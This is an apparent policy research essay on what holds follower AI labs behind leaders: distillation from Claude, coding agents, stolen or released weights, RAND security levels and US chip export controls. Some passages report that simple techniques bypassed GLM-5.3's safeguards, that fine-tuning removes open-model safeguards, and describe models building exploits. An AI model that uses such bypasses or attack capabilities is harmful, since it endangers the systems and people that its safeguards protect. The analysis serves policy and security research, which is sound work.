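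This limit is only partial. Strong models also make mistakes and correct them, so their records contain some recoveries. The small model in *No Second Run* did well on agentic tests after learning only from examples. A follower can also use a teacher's outputs to help with its own trial-and-error training. Anthropic says that some distillers wanted Claude to produce practice tasks, and that DeepSeek had it grade answers. Both would replace some of the skilled work of building environments and scoring, but the follower would still have to run the training and find out why attempts failed.

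A lab that trains on a leading model's outputs also can't pick up an ability that filters keep out of those outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at developing exploits. On this hypothesis, Moonshot trained the model largely on Claude's outputs, from which Anthropic's filters had removed most advanced hacking, so Kimi K3 picked up general coding and agentic skills but not exploit development. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards off, so the testers saw abilities that a lab training on the models' outputs could not easily have reached.

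Explanations other than filtering also fit the scores. Moonshot may have spent little effort on exploits, and GLM-5.2 did even worse than Kimi K3 on the same test. By September, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was building complete exploits on its own. Either Z.ai had taught it to do so without a leader's outputs, or the filters let more through than the hypothesis assumes. If filtering held Kimi K3 back, it did not hold back followers as a group for long.

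People disagree about what would happen if distillation from the leaders stopped. According to Axios, Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as detection improves. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) disagrees. It grants that frontier outputs give a model an excellent start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs most, since large companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

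Followers can also learn from each other's models. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects developers to keep using strong open-weight models as teachers, which removes the need for Claude or GPT and may be easier because anyone can modify an open model. These open models are months behind the frontier, though. They can help a slow follower catch up with the fastest one, including in agentic skills, but they don't shorten the fastest follower's lag. To shorten that lag, the fastest follower needs either a leader's newest outputs or its own engineering.

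### Coding agents as a source of skill

With a good enough coding agent, a developer could skip some of the learning. For example, a developer that has never built a system for running thousands of sandboxes could have an agent build one and repair it when it crashes.

Computer crime offers some evidence that AI can lower such barriers. Anthropic concluded, according to CyberScoop, that AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. The cases date from December 2025 to August 2026 and include a group of Chinese undergraduates who ran an operation to produce exploits. If AI lets students do work that used to take years of practice, it may also let engineers at a following lab use unfamiliar training software without that practice.

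Building models differs from hacking, though. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attempt worked and can easily try again, whereas a long training run is expensive and can fail for reasons that neither the engineer nor the agent recognises. An agent is likely to be most useful for software problems that many people have already solved, and least useful for faults that only a few leading labs have seen. Anthropic's cases also include only misuse that it detected, so they don't show how often unskilled users try and fail.

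The leading labs also have coding agents, and theirs are better. Epoch AI argues that frontier companies can run more copies of the best models on their own research, which could widen their lead even if the compute gap stays the same. In April 2026, it judged the gains so far to be perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. A leading lab can also use a new model before anyone else can, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China.

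These two effects can change a lag in opposite directions. Suppose a follower is six months of work behind, and a new agent doubles the speed of anyone who uses it. If both sides get the agent on the same day, the follower soon trails by only three months, since it does six months of work in three. If the leader has the agent to itself for four months, it gains four months of work, and the follower is then ten months of work behind. At double speed, that is a lag of five months, slightly shorter than before, even though the gap in capability has grown. If the leader keeps getting each better agent four months early, the gap keeps growing.

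Even if coding agents end up helping the leaders more, that wouldn't support premise 4, because the extra benefit would come from having newer models and enough chips to run many copies of them. Followers could still get the engineering skill that premise 3 depends on from an agent, including an open-weight one a few months old.

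## What a stolen or released model passes on

Followers hire people, buy environments and distil outputs to build models of their own. Someone who copies a finished model can skip all of that, so the need for tacit knowledge delays only people who want to build an equally capable model themselves.

### How training turns skill into weights

A developer trains an agent by adjusting its weights a little at a time. In simplified form, one step is

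w_new = w_old + η × g(w_old, E, S)

where w stands for the weights, E for the training environments, S for the scoring rules, g for the change that makes well-scored actions more likely, and η for the size of the step. The builders' skill enters through E and S, and through their decisions about what to change when a run goes wrong. Once training is over, the model chooses its actions by

action = π(w, s)

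where s is what the model currently sees and π is the fixed calculation that its design prescribes. E and S have dropped out. Someone who has never built a training environment still gets the benefit of thousands of them, because training has already stored their effect in w.

A copy of a model's weights costs almost nothing to make and works as well as the original, whereas somebody had to build a new TEA laser for every buyer.

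Having a copy of a model doesn't show its holder how to make the next one. The holder can't tell from the weights which tasks the model was trained on or how its engineers rescued a failing run. But the holder may learn some of the algorithmic insights behind the weights, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. The holder can also train the copy further, or use it to train other models without a provider cutting off access.

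Because the ability is in the weights, safeguards are hard to attach. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain that users can switch off any filter that sits outside the model. Users can also remove safeguards inside any model with enough further training, so developers can only hope to make their removal laborious.

A more durable safeguard is to keep the ability out of the weights by filtering the training data. Some teams have greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks this way, and one team's filtering used less than 1% of the training compute. But another team's filtering of data for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss did not work. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking ability, since attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Agentic capability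 would probably be even harder to leave out, because customers want agents for their ability to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes.

### What the holder still needs

The weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run them. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 takes up about 320 gigabytes, which fits on one large AI server, and Kimi K3 takes up about 2.8 terabytes, which usually needs more than one. People who don't own such machines can rent them.

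Running the model is cheap. At list prices, a full run on AISI's simulated network costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and far less with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Real costs may differ, because AISI ran the open models through other providers, and a user who wants to avoid being monitored by a provider has to rent or buy whole machines. An unreliable model also needs several attempts. If a run costs c and succeeds with probability p, each success costs c/p on average. At GLM-5.2's price and Kimi K3's success rate of one in ten, that would be $460.

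The holder also needs software to run the model and a harness to make it an agent. Developers who release weights usually help with this. TechInformed reports that Moonshot's page for Kimi K3 recommends three programs for running it. A thief gets no such help without stealing the instructions too, and may have to write software for an unfamiliar design.

The skill needed to operate an agent is harder to judge. Someone still has to choose the goal, give the agent the access it needs and recognise when it wrongly reports success. Tests tend to make operating an agent look easier than it is. UK AISI's simulated network, for example, has no active defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, once someone has told it to and given it initial access.

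Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that GLM-5.3 did its work on Firefox autonomously with only $1,000 of compute. They designed the experiment and knew what to ask for, so a beginner might not do as well.

Finally, a stolen copy does not improve, so it gives the thief an advantage over everyone else only until an equally good open model appears. If that model appears five months after the original's release, a thief who copies the original on release day is ahead for five months, and one who copies it three months earlier is ahead for eight. This helps explain why AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) treats unreleased models as the most tempting targets for a state that is close behind and wants to take the lead.

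The table gives rough judgements of how much each need holds back different holders.

| Need | State | Company | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Little | Little | Some, especially for the largest models |
| Harness and software | Little | Little | Little for a released model, a lot for a stolen one |
| Operating skill | Little | Some outside its own field | Some, but less as agents improve |
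| Updates | Some for a stolen model, unless it has a lab that can build on it | Little if it can switch to newer open models | Little if it can switch to newer open models |

Theft would most help a state with good engineers, which already has nearly everything except the model. A company would take a large legal risk by selling a stolen model but can build a business on a released one. A small group is unlikely to succeed in stealing from a well-defended lab, so it depends on what others publish.

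Small groups don't need to remove the safeguards themselves. Casper and colleagues found thousands of open text models that other people had already modified to disable them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who saw users of Russian-language forums discussing how easy it was to get round GLM-5.2's safeguards. Theft is therefore likely to give a few capable organisations a model some months before its release makes it available to everyone.

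### What defenders did with the head start

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar ability without safeguards. The most ambitious such effort began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged the model too good at building exploits to release generally, so it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in usage credits. By September, according to Fasano and colleagues, these organisations had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

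Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, mostly on tests of building exploits, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The review's conclusions about finding flaws are less certain. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on looking for them, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the model.

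Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages for defenders were fewer false alarms overall and better judgement of which flaws were serious. If so, much of the benefit came from money and attention, and defenders without access to a restricted model could have had some of it too.

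Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. A defender finishes in time only if

time to find + time to fix + time to install < preparation time

If finding a flaw takes one month, fixing it takes two, and getting the fix onto most machines takes three, then with five months to prepare, many users are still exposed for a month. Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, as happened in the Firefox experiment. Delivering fixes faster would therefore help defenders however long the lag is.

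### Whether an open model has matched Mythos Preview

In July, Kimi K3 did not reach the highest level of severity on any of the 41 browser flaws. In mid-August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks to test it and strengthen its controls. Z.ai released the weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

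Fasano and colleagues concluded that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". But GLM-5.3 is probably less reliable than Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result of any open model. According to Epoch AI's review, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs on a similar Irregular test. If the scenarios were the same, GLM-5.3 is still behind, because its average success rate can't be higher than 23%, the share of scenarios it completed at least once.

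Barry reports a lag of six to seven months, but the level of capability this implies depends on the starting date. Counting back from October gives March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared, while counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, when the frontier was much lower. Either way, GLM-5.3 can do the kind of work that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. That matters more to a defender than whether the two models score equally, because an attacker who can afford repeated attempts needs only one success.

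GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak as well. In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. This difference matters mainly for people who use Z.ai's own service because, as CAISI notes, anyone who runs an open model themselves can bypass even robust safeguards.

Z.ai argued that openness benefits defenders because small security teams and developers of open-source software should have such tools too, Baptista and Chen report. It also promised to audit selected open-source projects. In one case that supports this argument, the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The same article quotes a critic, Papadatos, who replies that attackers adapt faster,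 since a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware group can.

Commentators have disagreed about how much harm the restricted release of Mythos Preview prevented. In April, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. In the autumn, Nathan Lambert argued that an open release would have sped up existing trends without causing a catastrophe. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little visible change.

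A wave of critical vulnerabilities, which people called "Black October", followed a few weeks later and included some in the programming language PHP and the software platform GitLab. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word.

The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are weak evidence about what would have happened in April. Defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months when GLM-5.3 came out, and their work may partly explain the quiet. Black October is also weak evidence that open models are to blame, because defenders searching with closed models produce disclosures too.

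### Two RAND frameworks for security

If weights pass on an agent's abilities so completely, protecting them is a priority. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defined five classes of attacker and five security levels, each meant to stop the corresponding class. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended this framework to algorithmic insights. The last column gives examples of what their levels add.

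| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical resources for one operation | Examples of added protection for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Monitoring of important devices |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Formal compartments, no personal devices for research |
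| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Encrypted separation of compartments, strict travel policies |
| 5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Isolated sites, no remote work, possibly living quarters on site |

Even level 5 is no guarantee. RAND describes it as a system that someone could plausibly claim would stop most such operations.

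Outsiders can't tell which security level each company has reached. According to AI Frontiers, Google's documentation describes Gemini 2.5 as aligned with level 2, which is meant to stop opportunists but not organised criminals or foreign intelligence agencies. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. The leak involved access rather than weights, but it shows that a serious lapse doesn't require a sophisticated attacker.

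AI agents may also have made the attacker classes out of date. Ament and colleagues spent $1,000 on compute, which is the entire budget of a class 1 attacker, and OpenAI's newest models have broken into AISI's hardened network without help. If an amateur with an agent can do what used to take a team, a lab at level 2 is less secure than it was in 2024, even if its defences haven't changed.

### Why insights are harder to lock up

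A developer can keep weights on a few well-guarded servers. RAND's 2024 framework requires this from level 2 up and forbids copies on laptops, which rules out some kinds of theft. Researchers can still use the model through a controlled connection without having a copy of the weights.

Insights spread because researchers have to think and talk about them to do their work. AI Frontiers gives the example of a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023. The hacker obtained information about how OpenAI's researchers design models, which securing the model weights would not have prevented.

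For the 2026 framework, RAND asked 20 experts, ten at a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco and ten separately, to rate how feasible different kinds of attack would be for each class of attacker. The researchers listed 44 kinds of attack, from software flaws to physical break-ins and compromised suppliers. Most also apply to weights, but six are new and exist mainly because people can pass on insights in words. The experts worried most about people, including employees who reveal something in a casual conversation or a conference talk. These are expert judgements rather than a count of actual thefts.

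The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing research so that few people know all of it. At level 2, staff informally tell only those who need to know. Level 3 adds official lists of who may enter each compartment, level 4 enforces the divisions with encryption, and at level 5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Each member of the British mission to Los Alamos had seen only part of the project, which shows why this can work.

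A stolen insight is also useful to fewer people than stolen weights. RAND describes insights as multiplying the value of compute, which in simplified form means

effective compute = efficiency of methods × physical compute

The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a year of insights is equivalent to nearly tripling compute. A company with a tenth of the leader's chips that stole a year of insights would train as if it had more than a quarter of the leader's chips. A group with no chips for training would gain little beyond techniques that need little compute, such as better harnesses, unless it sold the insights to someone who could use them.

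An insight may be worth more than a model to a follower that can use it. In an example from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, someone who had stolen the method of training language models on human ratings before it was published could have improved every model they trained afterwards.

The more agents depend on tacit knowledge, the stronger the case for guarding weights first. A thief who steals the weights doesn't need the builders' experience, which documents alone don't provide. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

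### Whether secrecy slows the lab that practises it

Strict security can reduce the lead a lab is trying to protect. AI Frontiers argues that isolated networks could slow development and put off talented researchers used to Silicon Valley's openness, so a company with weaker security might reach an important capability first. RAND's experts mostly agreed that strong security is necessary and costly, but disagreed about whether the benefits justify the costs in particular companies.

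The burden of security is small at levels 1 and 2 and becomes noticeable at level 3. At levels 4 and 5, security changes how the whole organisation works. Separating staff into compartments is particularly awkward in AI because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. It may also block the spread of tacit knowledge inside the lab, because an engineer who can diagnose a failing run teaches others by working with them, and compartments limit which colleagues can work together.

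Nobody seems to have measured how much strict secrecy about insights slows a leading lab, but a rough calculation shows why the size of the slowdown matters. If secrecy slows the lab by 10%, the lab loses 1.2 months of progress every year. Suppose also that access to all the lab's private information would bring a follower 2.5 months closer, which is Buck's estimate of what such information is worth. Secrecy protects those 2.5 months only once, but the slowdown accumulates, so after about two years the lab has lost more than it saved. With a 2% slowdown, that would take more than ten years. Buck's estimate leaves out skills that take practice, but a spy would have trouble stealing those anyway.

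By the same calculation, the case for protecting weights is much stronger. If a follower six months behind steals the leader's newest weights, it immediately has an equal model, so a single theft erases the leader's six-month lead. Keeping the weights on guarded servers also interferes less with research, because colleagues can still talk freely.

However, RAND expects that the special buildings, vetted staff and separate suppliers needed for the highest security levels could take years to arrange, far longer than any one model stays ahead. A lab that waits until it has built a model worth that much protection will be too late to protect that model.

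## Export controls and whether chips or know-how hold followers back

Followers can make up for some of the know-how they lack by hiring, buying, copying and distilling. But premise 4 also requires that nothing else explains why they trail, and a shortage of compute is the obvious rival explanation. If that explanation is right, chip controls will hold followers back more than secrecy does.

### What compute explains in 809 models

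Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two explanations. The three MIT researchers collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They calculated each model's training compute as

c = 6 × N × D

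where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. They then fitted this regression:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the model's score y, corrected for guessing. The term δ is the same for all models released in the same period, so it captures methods the whole field has learned. The term ν is the same for all models from one developer and captures that developer's own advantage, its "secret sauce". The term ε is what is left over for an individual model.

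The estimated effect of compute on scores (β) is 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to 69%. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores and the developer explained 14–18%. Nearly half of the variation came from differences between individual models, even after allowing for who made them and when.

Compute matters far more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model in the earliest part of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in the latest part, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, which the study rounds to 80–90%. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute and scored 2.5 higher in log-odds. The regression attributes a gain of 2.9 to compute, 0.7 to shared methods and 0.3 to the difference between the two developers, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient for its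 size, which reduced the total gain to 2.5.

The effect of know-how is more evident in small, low-compute models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold over the period, with shared methods and developers' own methods contributing about equally. Microsoft, which trained many small models, used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, while DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. The regression estimate for OpenAI is about ten times, which would be a large advantage over DeepSeek, but the estimate is so uncertain that there could be no advantage at all.

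This is good evidence about exam questions, which limits its use here. Anyone who accepts premise 3 already expects know-how to matter little on a test like MMLU-Pro, so the finding doesn't count against that premise. The data also predate today's agents. The study leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because there were no figures for the compute they use while reasoning. Adding them made frontier progress appear less dependent on compute, though compute was still the largest factor.

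When the researchers repeated the regression on competition mathematics, developers' own methods mattered somewhat more than on MMLU-Pro. They suggest this is because some developers had targeted mathematics. Developers have since targeted agentic work at least as hard, so know-how might matter more on agentic tests too, but nobody seems to have run the same regression on them.

A regression like this also can't fully separate compute from skill. A company whose engineers can't keep a huge cluster of chips running never completes the training run, so it never appears in the data as a company with lots of compute and a bad model. Some of the measured effect of compute therefore comes from the ability to use it. For closed models, the compute figures are often outsiders' estimates, although the main results hold without those models.

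Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute. They also think methods may spread more slowly than people often assume, because some efficiency gains are specific to individual developers.

### How much of the lag a tenfold gap could explain

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI. Labs use most of their compute for experiments, so a lab with a tenth of the compute can test far fewer ideas. Some methods, including the transformer design behind today's language models, save more compute in larger training runs, so they help richer labs more.

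A rough calculation shows what such a gap could do by itself. Suppose a follower knows everything the leader knows but trains with G times less compute. It can then match the leader's model from the time when the leader's effective compute was G times smaller than it is now. If better methods multiply effective compute by a every year and extra chips multiply it by k, the lag in years is

lag = ln G / ln(a × k)

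The compute needed for a given performance has halved about every eight months, so a is about 2.8. If the leader's training compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold gap in compute means a lag of about 11 months. Most measured lags are shorter, so followers must be making up part of the gap. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows it severalfold. If distillation narrows it fourfold, the gap G falls to 2.5 and the lag to four and a half months, close to the four months that Epoch AI measured on its general index.

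Distillation may help less with long agentic tasks, because a student trained on someone else's successful runs gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. If it helps only half as much, G is 5 and the lag is eight months. Compute and distillation alone can therefore produce lags much like those AISI measured on its short problems and its network, so a longer agentic lag is not by itself evidence of tacit knowledge. The inputs here are only plausible guesses, and other guesses that gave know-how a role would fit just as well.

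Compute sets a rough level of capability, but skill and distillation can evidently move a developer some way above or below it. Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, so a company can have plenty of chips and use them badly. Conversely, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes Kimi K3 as approaching the leading American systems despite Moonshot's comparatively limited computing resources.

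Chinese developers behave as if they are short of chips. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reports that Moonshot wanted more of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips for a model much larger than Kimi K3. By November, the company was seeking remote access to chips in Europe, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026). *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of using banned Blackwell servers in Thailand, and that Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

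Companies don't go to this much trouble to get chips when they have enough, so chips are a real constraint. They may not be the only one, because the same companies are also accused of going to great lengths to distil American models, which would reduce their need for both compute and know-how.

### Why agents may need more compute

Trial-and-error training on long tasks takes a lot of compute because each attempt is long and the model learns nothing from most of them. In the earlier example, the model learned something from 99% of groups of eight attempts in mathematics, but from less than 5% of such groups on a 100-step task.

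If an attempt at the mathematics problem takes 10,000 tokens and an attempt at the long task takes 200,000, one useful group of attempts takes about 80,000 tokens in mathematics and about 35 million on the long task, more than 400 times as many. Developers reduce this gap by starting with easier tasks and giving credit for partial progress, but learning from long tasks still takes many more tokens.

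Experiments on long tasks also need more compute. To find out whether a new scoring rule works, a developer has to train a model on long tasks for a while and then test it on long tasks. If each experiment takes ten times as much compute as one in mathematics, a lab with few chips may have to give up most of them, while a lab with many chips can still run several versions side by side.

It is unclear how much this explains the lags of 2026. Kourabi and Patel's January estimates of about 5% for post-training are too low for long attempts to have been an overwhelming burden, but the estimates are old and leave out experiments.

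Compute and know-how are also linked, because a shortage of chips can lead to a shortage of skill. Engineers learn to diagnose failing training runs by watching runs fail, and every failed run uses chips, so a follower with a tenth of the compute gets fewer chances to learn. The sapphire physicists in Glasgow could work for days on one crystal because they had their own equipment, but a team that has to queue for chips can't do the same with a training run.

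### What the American rules cover

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has repeatedly widened the rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security now requires licences for chips going to firms headquartered in China, wherever those firms operate, as it confirmed in guidance described by CM Trade Law (2026). Under a January licensing rule (Federal Register, 2026), applicants must also name remote users in China and several other countries, and an independent laboratory must check every shipment.

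Until November 2026, however, Chinese companies could legally rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. BIS had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A developer in Beijing could therefore train a model on chips in a Malaysian data centre. BIS (2026) says its new rule, which took effect on 19 November, is meant to stop companies from getting round the chip controls this way.

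The rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the size of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, has about 16,000 units, so roughly 750 H100s would reach the threshold.

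Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies.

A per-data-centre threshold probably restricts some kinds of training more than others. Training a base model takes thousands of chips working closely together, while small experiments and the separate attempts in trial-and-error training are easier to spread over unconnected sites. The threshold may therefore hold back agentic training less than its size suggests.

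Knowledge is much harder to control than chips. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. But the control lists mainly cover knowledge connected with chips and computers, and they exempt anything already published. They have never covered an experienced engineer's sense of why training runs fail. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and it formally removed the control on weights in November 2026.

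On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after reports that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. The department let a small group of vetted users back into Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. HSF Kramer calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

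The legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and had often done so for chips. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog says the order is hard to fit within the export rules, partly because a model's future answers don't exist yet, so nobody has released them.

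Since then, the government has reviewed some models before release under a voluntary framework, which it had not published as of October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the arrangement as a de facto licensing system.

An order like the one in June can stop foreigners from using or distilling a model, but not from building their own. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 just over two weeks after Commerce lifted the controls.

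### What the controls have done so far

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters reported this in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Longer gaps between releases increase a developer's average lag, even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose each model is four months behind at release and the frontier moves steadily. With six months between releases, the lag grows from four months to ten before the next model arrives, and averages seven. With a year between releases, it grows to sixteen months and averages ten.

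That is only one company's lag, though, and proliferation depends on the fastest follower. When several companies release models at different times, one of them usually has a fairly new model. The new rule is more serious than a delay at one company because it could slow all the Chinese developers at once. Ahmed's estimate that the gap could reach nine months seems reasonable on these figures.

Moonshot's expectation is a forecast about losing all foreign chips, which may never happen. It may get licences, find chips elsewhere or use Chinese ones. The sources are anonymous, and a company has a reason to describe the controls as painful if it wants them loosened, or to play them down if it wants investors' money.

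According to the same report, Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but did not. One source attributes the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation at the American labs, and says the new chip rule could push the release into early 2027 or later. If that is right, distillation was still saving Z.ai a good deal of work, and the American labs have begun to limit that saving.

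Z.ai released another model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it perform like models with 2 to 3 trillion. If independent tests confirm this, the design has made up for much of the difference in size, at least for one release.

The next few months are a natural test of whether chips hold followers back. If compute is the main constraint, lags should grow after the 90 days end, and agentic lags should grow most if agents need more compute. But the American labs have tightened their defences against distillation at almost the same time, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any slowdown.

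### Which policies work in which case

The table compares four policies under three assumptions about what holds followers back. The entries are judgements about how long the leaders would keep their advantage in agents, and leave out costs such as lost sales.

| Policy | Know-how is the main constraint | Compute is the main constraint | Neither holds followers back for long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Some effect, because fewer experiments mean slower learning | Large effect | A few months at most |
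| Limits on knowledge transfer | Possibly large, but may drive skilled people away | Small effect | Small effect |
| Weight security | Very large, because a thief would get the results of the missing know-how | Large, because a thief would skip the cost of training | Protects each new model until an equal open one appears |
| Limits on distillation | Moderate, because outputs carry some of the know-how | Moderate, because followers lose a saving in compute | Small and temporary |

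Securing model weights is the only policy that is clearly worthwhile in all three cases, at whichever of RAND's security levels a lab can manage. A stolen model replaces both the engineers and the training run, so it helps a thief who lacks either one. If compute is the constraint, chip controls add protection, because a thief with few chips can run only a few copies of a stolen agent at once.

The case for limiting knowledge transfer is strongest if tacit knowledge is the main constraint, but limits could also do the most damage in that case. Tacit knowledge is held by people, and many of the people at the leading American labs are foreign. If the government barred them from the most sensitive work, some would probably leave and take with them the experience the policy was supposed to protect. Rules based on nationality can also be blunt. The June order covered even foreigners living and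 working in the United States. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over its teams' loss of access.

Limits on distillation have a moderate effect in both of the first two cases, so they are a safer choice for anyone unsure which case is true. The leading labs can also impose them without a new law, by watching for suspicious accounts and hiding parts of a model's reasoning. But a follower can learn from other followers' open models instead, so these limits are likely to hold back the fastest followers more than the rest.

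Chip controls depend most on correctly identifying what holds followers back. The evidence suggests that compute is a larger constraint than know-how, though this is clearer for general ability than for agents. The third case can't be ruled out either. In July, followers fully completed AISI's network for the first time, within about three months of the leaders. This was before the remote-access rule but after almost four years of chip controls.

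### Self-reliance and weights already released

Critics argue that China is learning to manage without American chips because of the controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that developers short of hardware have made their methods more efficient. It accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but notes that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should abandon export controls that miss their aims and have serious drawbacks. A commentary in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denying technology to rivals keeps the United States ahead.

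A shortage of chips may well push followers to use compute more efficiently, but this helps them catch up less than it might seem, because the leaders can copy any efficient method that followers publish. Epoch AI also notes that many of the most notable innovations have come from the labs with the most compute.

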